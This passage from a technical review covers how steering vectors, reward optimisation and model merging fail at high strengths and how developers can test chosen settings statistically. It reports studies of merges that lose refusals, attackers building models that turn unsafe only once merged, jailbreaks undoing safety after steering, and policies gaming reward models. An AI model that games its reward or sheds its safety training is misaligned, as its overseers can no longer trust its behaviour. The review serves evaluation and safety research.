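| 7B: mathematics reward model and code | 68.1 | 53.7 | 67.6 |

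PRISM brings every merge back to about the starting model's score, largely because it brings the weights back close to the starting model's. For the 7B mathematics and code merge, PRISM's change to the weights was only 2.2% as long as the plain average's. As a control, Lee and colleagues scaled the whole average down to the same length, and this model scored 68.1. PRISM did have an advantage on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where it scored 65.9%, compared with 62.2% for the control and 62.8% for the starting model.

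The repaired merge still scored only 30.2% on MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 53.6% for its mathematics parent. By Cao and colleagues' measure, that is a loss of 44%. Lee and colleagues count the repair as successful because they compare the merge with the starting model, but a developer who wanted both parents' skills would still be disappointed.

### Safety after merging

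Lee and colleagues tested only capabilities and advise developers to test safety separately. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues had already found, in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), that popular merging methods pass on a parent model's misalignment along with its expertise. As a remedy, they generate examples of safe behaviour and examples from each parent model's subject, then use both to optimise the merge.

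More recent tests show that the starting model matters too. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges from three safety-trained starting models. They added the weight difference of either a mathematics model or an uncensored model to each starting model, using four methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1. They sent every merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as a failure when two classifiers both labelled it harmful.

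Before merging, Qwen2.5 7B failed on 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B on 17%. Adding the uncensored model raised these rates to as much as 61% and 54%. Adding the mathematics model lowered them, although Ma and colleagues attribute most of that drop to how the classifiers scored copyright requests. Mistral 7B failed on 48% of requests before merging and became worse with either addition, so merging in a harmless model can weaken a model whose safety training is already poor.

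Qwen and Llama differed greatly under attack, which the fixed requests had not shown. Ma and colleagues tested 50 requests using an automated attack that adapts its wording to the model. For the mathematics merges at c = 0.6, the failure rate rose from 10% to 28% with Qwen and from 6% to 12% with Llama. These samples are small, but the difference was clearer under another attack, where failure rates were 66% to 76% for Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% for Llama's.

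A merged model's weakness to attacks may already exist in the starting model. A mathematics merge of Gemma 2 9B failed on only 2% of fixed requests but 60% of attacks, while the starting model had failed on 64% of attacks. Testing the starting model with the same attack would have revealed the weakness before the merge.

Ma and colleagues also tried to identify unsafe parent models from their weights alone. They measured how much of each parent's change lay in the directions that a known refusal-removal procedure alters. The overlap was about 99% for the model uncensored with that procedure. It was only 0.1% for another model, uncensored through ordinary fine-tuning, but merging that model into Qwen raised the failure rate from 20% to 47%.

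Merging two models with useful safety training can also erase much of what one of them learned. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a model trained to refuse harmful requests with one trained to classify them. The merged models still refused harmful requests but largely lost the ability to classify them. The refusal training had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as the classification training, so it dominated the merge. Methods such as TIES, which reduce conflicts between the models' weight changes, do not reliably protect safety either. In the *SafeMERGE* (2025) experiments, TIES made one merged model safer than plain averaging did, but in some other cases it increased harmfulness.

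### Several steering vectors at once

Steering vectors can also weaken each other or overshoot. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or the use of rhetorical questions, and tested them on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they applied two vectors together, the average trait score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 16 to 40 points lower than with one vector at a time.

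Some of this loss comes from averaging. One of their methods scales each vector to length 1, averages the vectors and multiplies the result by a fixed strength of about twice the typical vector's original length. With n traits, each vector's coefficient is therefore roughly 2/n, or 1 for two traits and 0.5 for four. At one layer of Qwen, this method kept the text coherent (97 out of 100) but weakened the traits by 40 points.

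Applying each vector at a different layer, at the strength that worked best when used alone, avoids this dilution. But on Qwen, the traits were still 27 points weaker than when each vector was applied alone, and coherence averaged only 41, because the model could not handle both full-strength changes at once.

Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four traits on summaries and emails. Trait scores fell with every method as they added vectors, and with four vectors most methods averaged zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. The text became more coherent with the length-1 method, as expected if the average vector was getting shorter. They suggest that developers may need to raise the strength each time they add a trait, which means retesting each combination.

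### Whether tests of the parents can certify the merge

Tests of the parent models can give a developer good reasons to reject a merge, such as an uncensored parent or a starting model that is easy to attack, but good results are not enough to justify accepting one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare models that refuse harmful requests individually but become unsafe when merged. Even without an attacker, the merge of the Japanese and biomedical parents collapsed, although each parent had improved at its own subject.

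*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that any mixture of an instruction-tuned model and its base model is at least as safe as the base model, which it calls a "safety floor". In tests on two model pairs, safety scores for toxic text fell towards the base model's level as the base model's share increased, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. These results are reassuring for those pairs, but a mixture's behaviour need not lie between that of its parents, as the Qwen2.5 coding mixture showed. A mixture could also lose the training that made it refuse harmful requests but keep enough instruction-following ability to answer them well.

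A certificate for a parent model applies to the merged model only if there is a proven limit on how much behaviour can change between the two sets of weights. The weight-noise guarantee of Chen and colleagues covers only weight changes far smaller than those in most merges.

Twelve parent models allow 4,083 combinations of two or more, before counting different choices of coefficients. The developer cannot test them all, but can test the one chosen for release. That test needs more than benchmark averages. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, which covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reports that merging can degrade a model's text even when its overall performance appears to improve.

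## How the three kinds of failure compare

A model pushed too far can produce broken text, write fluently but give wrong or harmful answers, or lose a skill it used to have. Researchers mostly report broken text from steering, fluent but wrong answers from reward optimisation, and lost skills from extended or merged weights. This pattern may partly reflect what they measured, since steering papers usually score coherence and merging papers usually report benchmarks. A fair comparison needs experiments that scale different kinds of change and measure their effects in the same way.

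### Vectors and weight edits on one scale

Xu and colleagues used their shared equation to run such an experiment. They scaled three kinds of edit to a single layer: a steering vector, an ordinary weight change, and a low-rank adapter (LoRA). A LoRA forms the weight change by multiplying two thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to train. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions about psychopathic attitudes, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench.

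For each prompt they fixed two answers, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite, and computed the model's probabilities P₊ and P₋ for them. From these they calculated

preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋))

Utility here is a measure of task competence. Suppose steering lowers P₊ from 30% to 18% and P₋ from 10% to 2%. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2 because the model now favours the positive answer nine to one instead of three to one. Utility falls from −0.4 to −1.4 because both answers become less likely.

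This works well when the only valid answers are "yes" and "no". With open-ended prompts, a model that writes a different but equally good answer also loses utility. An optional correction for length, which averages the loss over tokens, can make the two probabilities add up to more than 1, which leaves the formula undefined.

All three kinds of edit gave similar curves. Preference rose roughly linearly at small c, curved through a transitional range and then flattened. Utility was highest near c = 0, fell as the edit grew in either direction and eventually levelled off.

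Xu and colleagues explain both curves with one idea. Activations in normal use stay near a curved surface that the later layers can interpret, and moving them in a straight line eventually takes them off it. They represent the loss with a validity factor,

D(c) = (1 + (c − c₀)²/L)^(−p)

which is 1 at c₀ and falls on either side. The fitted curves are

preference = (αc + β) · D(c) + b

utility = β′ · D(c) + b′

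with separate values of c₀, L and p for positive and negative c. Across 42 combinations of model, dataset and training method, the preference curve explained at least 95% of the variation in 36, and 83% in the worst case. The utility curve explained at least 96% in all of them.

The fit measures only the shape of the response, so a vector can fit well and still have little effect. On Gemma, a plain difference-of-means vector had a preference fit of 0.97 on the psychopathy questions, but steering with it raised accuracy on them only from 50% to 53%.

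### What small coefficients reveal about the peak

Xu and colleagues fitted each curve to the whole sweep, including strengths where the response had already flattened. The preference curve has nine parameters, so it can fit many smooth shapes, and a close fit does not show that anyone could have located the peak from small coefficients.

That would be hard because D(c) is approximately 1 − (p/L)(c − c₀)² near c₀, so data there constrain the ratio p/L but only weakly constrain p itself. The following example sets α to 1 and β, b and c₀ to 0, and keeps p/L at 0.02.

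| c | p = 0.5, L = 25 | p = 1, L = 50 | p = 2, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 3.54 | 3.33 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 4.85 | 2.22 | 0.80 |
| Peak | none | c = 7.1 | c = 5.8 |

Up to c = 2, the three curves differ by less than half a per cent, which no realistic evaluation could detect. At c = 20, the highest curve is six times the lowest. With p below 0.5, preference would keep rising indefinitely.

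Xu and colleagues tested one kind of prediction by fitting curves on training prompts and applying them unchanged to new prompts. For steering vectors, the preference curves explained between 65% and 99% of the variation in 17 of 18 cases. The curves for weight edits transferred much less reliably. On AxBench, all four preference curves for weight edits did worse than a flat line at the average, and the lowest R² was −12.03. The same formula explained at least 95% of the variation in those four cases when Xu and colleagues refitted its parameters to the new prompts, so the general shape of the curves still held. Each AxBench concept had only eight test prompts, which may account for some of the change in the parameters.

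An earlier result looks more like a forecast than it is. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions in the manner of five personas, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. In their model, the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona are

a · c + b + γ · N^(1−k)

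where N is the number of example answers in the prompt and a, b, γ and k are fitted. Its predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. But they left out strengths by tenfold cross-validation, so most of them lay between strengths that the fit included. They also kept to the range in which the response moved steadily in one direction, because stronger steering left the region where the model applied.

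Within that range, the effects of steering and examples add together, so a steering strength that rarely produces a behaviour on short prompts can make it the usual response once the prompt contains enough examples of it. Bigelow and colleagues predicted the number of examples needed with a correlation of 0.97.

The best-of-n forecast by Gao and colleagues is better evidence, because they chose the formula before they collected the results at large n. But they could predict only the gold reward. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, and their fits consistently underestimated it at larger distances.

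### Steering with a difference between opposites

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, found that whether a developer edits weights or activations can matter a great deal on unfamiliar prompts, even though the two approaches produced similar curves in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

They generated answers to simple questions under two system prompts, one asking for a trait and the other for its opposite. They then removed the system prompts and fine-tuned two copies of a model θ₀, one on each set of answers. The resulting weights, θ₊ and θ₋, give the direction

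w = θ₊ − θ₋

Contrastive weight steering adds c · w to the original model. Anything both copies learned equally, such as the answer format, cancels in the subtraction. In merging terms, the two copies have coefficients of c and −c, so the result lies outside the triangle formed by the three trained models for every positive c. If the two copies had moved in exactly opposite directions, c = 0.5 would reproduce θ₊, and any higher value would extrapolate past it.

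Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with steering vectors built from the same kind of data. They tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, and their tests differed more from the training questions than the tests in earlier work on steering did. The vectors had surprisingly little effect on the results. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone.

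They also steered the model towards "evil" behaviour and asked it multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. The vectors transferred less well when the model answered directly. When it reasoned first, steering with vectors produced more answers that contradicted its reasoning, although the result depended heavily on the exact format of the question.

In a third test, they trained a model on school mathematics problems that it never refused, then tried to restore its refusals using a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests. They tested it on harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals on these requests, but a vector made from the same refusal data did not. Ordinary training on a mixture of the mathematics and refusal data also generalised surprisingly far, so weight steering may not be necessary here.

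Fierro and Roger conclude that weight steering often gives more control than activation steering on unfamiliar inputs before general abilities degrade. They note that their tasks were simple and that they checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. Their main comparison also covers only one method of activation steering, and others may do better. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes two earlier studies. In one, steering against sycophancy worked only at a few attention heads. In the other, vectors for doubt and scrutiny reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a purpose-built vector did.

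These results are compatible with how poorly Xu and colleagues' curves for weight edits transfer. The shift from a weight edit depends on the input, so the edit may adapt to an unfamiliar prompt, but the strength of its effect there is also harder to predict. A developer who switches from vectors to weight edits for broader control may therefore need to test more kinds of prompt.

### Why large coefficients favour extreme outputs

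Several of these methods share a piece of mathematics that explains much of what happens at high c. Suppose the log-probability of every output y changes linearly with c, apart from a term that keeps the total at 1:

log p_c(y) = log p₀(y) + c · s(y) − (a term that is the same for every y)

Here s(y) is the log-ratio between the output's probability at c = 1 and at c = 0, up to a shared constant. For any two outputs,

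p_c(y)/p_c(z) = p₀(y)/p₀(z) · exp(c · (s(y) − s(z)))

If s(y) is larger than s(z), this ratio grows without limit, so all the probability ends up on the outputs with the largest s, as it did on token C in the three-token example.

The formula also gives the coefficient at which y overtakes z:

c = log(p₀(z)/p₀(y)) / (s(y) − s(z))

If one output starts a million times less likely than another but has a log-ratio larger by 3, it overtakes the other at c = 4.6. The switch can be abrupt for whole answers, because small per-token differences add up. If the log-ratios of two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 per token, they differ by 20 in total, and raising c by less than 0.5 moves the odds between the answers from 1:99 to 99:1.

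Like M in the theory of steering, the average of s never falls as c rises, so quality falls only if s stops measuring it well. Xu and colleagues measure preference as the log-ratio of two outputs, so the formula predicts a straight line across all values of c. The formula stops describing the model where their curves bend.

### Where the argument is exact

The linear formula holds exactly for the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, where s = r/β, and for combining two models' probabilities over whole answers, where s is the log-ratio of those probabilities. It also holds in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified theory of steering, where s is M.

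Best-of-n sampling follows the same rule. If ties are rare, it multiplies the probability of a response with proxy rank u by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The log-probability is therefore linear in n − 1, with log u in place of s. As n grows, the probability concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy scores, even if their gold reward is poor.

For edits inside a real network, the formula is only a first approximation. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared small changes to a layer's weights with small shifts in its activations. The two have nearly the same effect, except that fine-tuning can also change the layer's last weight matrix. No shift before the layer can reproduce that change, but a shift after the layer can make up for it. In both cases, the approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the change, so it gets worse as c rises.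 *First-Order Steering* (2026) similarly derives steering vectors from weight changes and bounds the error.

Real reinforcement learning doesn't follow the ideal formula closely either. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that varying the strength of the KL penalty didn't affect a policy's initial response to a change in reward. Later, the response levelled off at about half of what the formula implies. So halving β, which doubles c in the ideal solution, may not double it in a model trained for a limited time.

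The formula suggests why reward optimisation tends to leave text fluent. Suppose a gibberish answer has 100 tokens, each 100 times less likely under the reference model than the tokens of a sensible answer. Its log-probability is then lower by 460. The reward model gives one score to the whole answer, so scoring the gibberish 5 points higher with β = 0.05 adds only 100 to its log-probability, and the sensible answer stays far more likely. A fluent answer with a flaw that the reward model scores highly doesn't start with such a low probability. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies higher scores, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed.

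Steering acts at every token, so an advantage of 5 per token adds up to 500 over a 100-token answer, which is enough to make the gibberish more likely. Implicit rewards also add up over tokens, which may be why the combined chat model discussed earlier ran its words together at c = 10. In a real transformer, normalisation eventually caps the effect of a steering vector, but by then the output no longer follows the prompt.

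### Forecasting from the slope

The linear formula supports one kind of forecast without knowledge of the full curve. For any measurable feature f of an output, such as its length,

change in the average of f per unit of c = covariance of f with s

The covariance depends on the current outputs, so it gives the slope at the current setting and says nothing certain about settings further away.

Wang and colleagues tested this on edits to a reward model. They made eight versions that gave higher or lower scores to headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, and kept an unedited control. For six partly trained policies, they sampled answers, scored them with the original and edited reward models, and computed the covariance of each feature with the difference in score. They recorded these covariances as forecasts before starting 54 training runs of 200 steps.

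The forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes whose predicted sign was the same for all six policies, and explained 82% of the variation in their size. Wang and colleagues fitted the overall scale afterwards, so the 82% shows that they predicted the relative sizes well. With the scale fixed in advance, the forecasts explained 66% of the variation for three real upgrades of the reward model. Under a rule set beforehand, Wang and colleagues left out two of the eight edits because answers grew so long that 48% and 30% of them reached the length limit, although a developer would most want a warning in such cases.

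Wang and colleagues also forecast which edits would widen the gap between proxy and gold reward. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted ranking correlated with the actual one at 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, but the real upgrades kept their order. When they recomputed the covariance at a later checkpoint, some of the incentives had grown or changed sign.

Forecasts of when a policy will collapse have been less accurate. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents with an added reward for prediction, and its registered forecast was that weaker models would collapse sooner and the 8-billion-parameter model last. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did collapse first, at step 30, but the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 65, before the 4-billion-parameter model at step 85. The paper's revised explanation is that the largest model learns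 everything faster, including how to be predictable.

### The methods side by side

The table gives the usual pattern for each method.

| | Steering vector | Reward optimisation | One weight difference | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the data fitted | An average difference in activations | Scores for the kinds of response compared | Two checkpoints | Each parent separately |
| What goes beyond the data | The size of the shift | The kinds of response the model writes | The length of the weight change | The combination of changes |
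| Main source of error | Later layers receive unfamiliar activations | The score is wrong on unfamiliar responses | Training would have changed direction, and noise and shortcuts grow | Changes conflict or add up too far |
| Usual form of failure | Broken text | Fluent but wrong text | Lost skill | Lost skill, including refusal |
| What detects it | Coherence scores and loss on ordinary text | New gold scores or an answer key | Benchmarks for the skill | Tests of each parent's skills and of refusals |
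| Whether more data moves the peak | Yes, in one test | Yes, but slowly | Inconsistent | Little evidence |

The evidence for the last row is much stronger for reward optimisation than for steering. The steering evidence comes from Bas and Novak's vegan persona, where vectors built from more examples still worked at higher strengths. For reward optimisation, Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gold reward grows roughly with √(log M), and the trend held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

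More data can also strengthen a shortcut in the data, as Zheng and colleagues suspect happened with length in their DPO experiment. Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. They also found that smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

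For merges, the closest evidence suggests the opposite. The merge of the Japanese and biomedical parent models collapsed only after further training, though that training used a higher learning rate.

The methods also differ in how easily a developer can undo the damage. Setting c to 0 restores a steered model at once, and the original weights are still available after a merge or an extrapolation. A policy that has collapsed in training may not recover when the cause is removed. In the *Dark Room* experiments, neither 120 more training steps nor gradually reducing the added reward to zero restored a collapsed policy, so the developer would need an earlier checkpoint.

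### Failures that break the pattern

Each method can also fail in ways the table associates with another method. For example, the insecure-code vector produced coherent but harmful answers at some strengths, and a coherence check would have passed all of them.

Steering can also remove a skill while the text still looks normal. Raj chose steering strengths under a three-point limit on benchmark losses. At those strengths, average accuracy on GSM8K, which was not used to choose them, fell by 10.2 points. Each test used 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings. In free writing, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.9 to about 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. If the response were linear, the two would have moved the score in opposite directions.

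Under reward optimisation, a model can give fluent but wrong answers for a while before its text breaks down. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward held at about 0.50 at step 1,000, though the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. By step 1,302, the outputs were so long that they hit the length limit. Doubling the limit did not help, because the reward gave points for things other than correctness.

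The same method can also succeed on some behaviours and fail on others within one model. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) steered gpt-oss-20b on six behaviours. Activation steering was stronger than the paper's own method on three of them, but it broke the text in almost every example on the other three, which concerned refusal, prompt injection and seeking wealth.

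A model does not always get steadily worse past some point. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter model on 50 tasks in which it could use tools or ask the user for help. A vector for eagerness to use tools made the model worse at c = 2, where it called no tool in 58% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. At c = 3, that share fell to 26%, and the model made about three times as many tool calls as without steering, nearly all of them web searches. With so few tasks, the rise at c = 2 could be due to chance, but the fall from 58% to 26% is unlikely to be.

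The effects of the autonomy and deference vectors followed the familiar pattern of rising and then collapsing, while the persistence and risk vectors only suppressed the model's normal behavior. None of the vector's length, its layer, or how well it had separated the training examples predicted which pattern occurred.

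## Testing the model at the setting where it will be used

Suppose a developer tests a model at c = 1.5, the setting where it will be used. How much the results prove depends on the number of prompts, where they came from and how the developer chose 1.5.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the developer draws n prompts independently from last month's traffic, samples one answer to each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

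upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If none of 3,000 prompts produces a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.10%. This bound needs no assumption about how the model works or how its behaviour varies with c. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses a two-sided version, which reserves half of the 5% error probability for a lower bound and so gives 0.12%. The test is still useful if there are a few failures, since the one-sided bound rises only to 0.16% with one failure in 3,000 and 0.26% with three.

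The prompts have to be independent. If the developer made 3,000 prompts by rewording each of 100 requests 30 times, all the versions of a request might fail together. The test would then contain only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and a run with no failures would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Developers usually try several coefficients and keep the one with the best result, which makes that coefficient look better than it is. Suppose seven coefficients all have a true failure rate just above 0.10%, and the developer tests each on its own 3,000 prompts. Each coefficient has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 30% chance that at least one of the seven will show none. If the developer picks that one and reports that its failure rate is at most 0.10%, the report is wrong.

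The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of settings. With seven coefficients, each test gets 0.05/7, or 0.7%, and the bound after a clean run rises to

1 − (0.05/7)^(1/3,000) = 0.16%

This bound holds whichever coefficient the developer picks, even if all seven were tested on the same prompts.

Average scores have the same problem. If a model's true accuracy is 60% at each of seven coefficients and the developer tests each coefficient on 500 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. The highest of the seven scores will average about 63% if the errors are independent. Using the same questions for every coefficient reduces this overestimate because the errors are then correlated.

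The simplest remedy is to choose the coefficient on one set of prompts and then test it, unchanged, on another set, as Raj did. If the second test uses only that setting, its result needs no correction.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) give a procedure in *Learn then Test* for choosing a setting with a guaranteed limit on its risk. They developed it for settings such as an image classifier's confidence threshold, but it works equally well for a coefficient.

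The developer first chooses a list of coefficients, a maximum failure rate α and a permitted chance of error δ. For each coefficient, the null hypothesis is that the true failure rate exceeds α. The developer runs the model at that coefficient on n prompts, counts the failures and computes a p-value, the probability of seeing this few failures or fewer if the true rate were exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the coefficient meets the limit.

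The last step is to decide which p-values are small enough. The Bonferroni correction requires each to be at most δ divided by the number of coefficients. Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ as the threshold for each p-value, but the developer must set the order of the coefficients in advance and stop at the first one that fails. For steering or extrapolation, the natural order is from weak to strong.

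The following invented example uses 1,000 prompts, α = 1% and δ = 5%.

| c | Failures | p-value | Fixed order | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0005 | accept | accept |
| 1 | 2 | 0.003 | accept | accept |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.010 | accept | reject |
| 2 | 4 | 0.029 | accept | reject |
| 2.5 | 9 | 0.457 | stop | reject |
| 3 | 3 | 0.010 | not reached | reject |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00004 | not reached | accept |

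Fixed-order testing can use the full 5% for every test because it cannot accept any coefficient whose true failure rate is above 1% without first accepting the weakest such coefficient. The chance of accepting that one is at most 5%, so with probability at least 95%, every accepted coefficient meets the limit. The developer can then choose the accepted coefficient with the best target score, even on the same data.

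The benefit grows with the length of the list. In one photo-labelling experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues considered 1,001 thresholds with δ = 10%, for which the Bonferroni correction requires p-values below 0.0001.

The guarantee does not require the failure rate to rise steadily with c. If the rate dips again at c = 3, the procedure misses a usable setting, but the guarantee still holds. A developer who suspects such a dip can start the sequence at several points and divide δ among them. The procedure also doesn't need a smoothness assumption, as forecasts from inside the range do, because the developer runs the model at each coefficient being tested.

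The guarantee requires prompts drawn independently from the same distribution as users' prompts. If a developer calibrates on polite questions and then releases the model to people trying to break it, the guarantee doesn't cover those people's prompts. The developer must also fix the order and the limit before anyone looks at the results.

The last row of the table shows why it matters which failure is tested for. With the insecure-code vector at c = 5, the model produced only broken text and therefore gave no harmful answers. Bonferroni correctly accepts this setting as harmless, even though the model is unusable there.

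### Settings between the tested ones

A model that passes its tests at c = 1 and c = 1.5 may still fail at c = 1.25. The developer can avoid this problem by offering customers only the tested values.

A limit on how fast the rate of harmful answers can change with c could bound the rate between tested settings, but the limit would have to be realistic. With the insecure-code vector, the rate rose by 28.8 percentage points between c = 2 and c = 2.5. If it could change that fast elsewhere, it could reach almost 15% at c = 1.25 even if it were at most 0.16% at c = 1 and c = 1.5.

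Angelopoulos and colleagues also considered a bound that holds for every setting simultaneously, but found that it performed poorly in practice because it guarantees more than the user needs. Testing many settings is also harder for a language model than for a classifier, because a tester can apply every possible threshold to the classifier's stored scores but has to generate new answers from the language model for each new coefficient.

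A developer who wants to offer a continuous range could instead draw a coefficient at random for each test prompt, in proportion to how often customers are expected to use it. If none of 3,000 such pairs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate, averaged over prompts and coefficients, is 0.10%. That average can hide a narrow range of coefficients where the model fails more often. If the model fails on 5% of prompts at the coefficients that 1% of customers choose, those failures add only 0.05 percentage points to the average.

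### What to measure

Most evaluations of steering check the target behaviour and perhaps fluency or a general benchmark. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé argue for also testing whether the model keeps closely related behaviours, and whether it still keeps them under unfamiliar conditions.

Their example is over-refusal, in which a safety-trained model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to protect is refusing requests that really are harmful. To create the unfamiliar conditions, they put jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training, in front of the harmful requests.

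The study tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each method, it tried strengths from 0.5 to 4 and kept the strength with the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. The table shows results in per cent before and after steering with difference-of-means vectors. The data for these vectors included refusals of harmful requests, to make steering less likely to remove such refusals.

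| Model | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

A developer who read only as far as the fourth column could reasonably have released three of these models, but all four became much less safe under jailbreaks. The other methods had the same weakness. One of them removes from the vector any overlap with the direction for genuine refusal. With Qwen, it made replies to plain harmful requests 5 points safer, but replies under jailbreaks were still 12 points less safe.

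Goyal and Daumé suggest this happens because harmful requests with a jailbreak lie much closer to harmless requests in Qwen's activations than plain harmful requests do, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also acts on harmful ones with a jailbreak. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of one layer, so the explanation is plausible but not established. The way they chose the strength also matters, because their validation data contained no jailbreaks.

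Adding jailbreaks to the validation data would help against those particular jailbreaks. The robustness test had 2,500 prompts, made by combining 25 jailbreaks with 100 requests, so it is closer to 25 independent samples when used to estimate how the model handles new jailbreaks. Even if none of the 25 succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate of new jailbreaks would be 11%.

Steering can also affect behaviours that have no obvious connection to the target. In *SteeringSafety*, a revision of the 2025 SteeringControl benchmark, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models on refusal, hallucination and bias. They measured the effects on 18 datasets covering subjects as varied as flattery, brand preference, moral judgement and political opinion.

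Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, so a standard reasoning benchmark would not have revealed a problem. Social behaviours such as flattery changed most, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by as much as 25 points to the right or 28 to the left, depending on the model, and few developers trying to reduce hallucinations would think to test for that. Reasoning can also suffer, as Raj's results on GSM8K showed.

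Siu and colleagues summarise side effects as the square root of the average squared change across all the datasets outside the target. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses, but the score can still hide a large change on one dataset. A score of 10 points could mean that all 16 datasets moved by 10 points, or that one moved by 40 and the rest stayed still, so the developer needs to see the result for each dataset.

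A low-compute screen used when choosing the steering vector's layer and coefficient discarded any combination that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without the screen, steering on refusal and hallucination was more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target kind reduced side effects in those two areas, but worked badly for bias because the prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

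Learn then Test can enforce limits on several behaviours together. The developer computes a p-value for each behaviour at a given coefficient and uses the largest. If the coefficient violates one of the limits, that behaviour's p-value has at most a δ probability of being small enough to pass, and the largest p-value can't be smaller. Adding behaviours requires no further correction, but it makes it harder for a safe coefficient to pass. If each of ten independent tests would accept a safe coefficient 90% of the time, all ten would accept it only 35% of the time.

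### Gains that hide losses

An average can improve while the model gets worse on many inputs. In this invented example, a model answers the same 1,000 questions at c = 0 and c = 1.5.

| | Right at c = 1.5 | Wrong at c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at c = 0 | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong at c = 0 | 90 | 210 |

Accuracy on a 1,000-question test rises from 70% to 73%, but the model now gets 60 questions wrong that it used to get right. From the two accuracy figures alone, the number of such losses could be anywhere from 0 to 270. Most developers would accept the trade if the 60 questions were scattered at random, but a hospital would not if they were mostly about drug doses.

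A tester therefore has to compare answers question by question. This matters especially for steering, because a vector can push a third of inputs the wrong way. Some answers would change anyway because of random sampling, so the tester should also run the model twice at c = 0 to see how many do. The tester can then include the share of newly wrong answers in Learn then Test as a risk with its own limit. Here the observed share is 6%, and its 95% upper bound is about 7.4%.

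### Failures that appear only with repetition

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million answers without a failure. For failures this rare, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each prompt.

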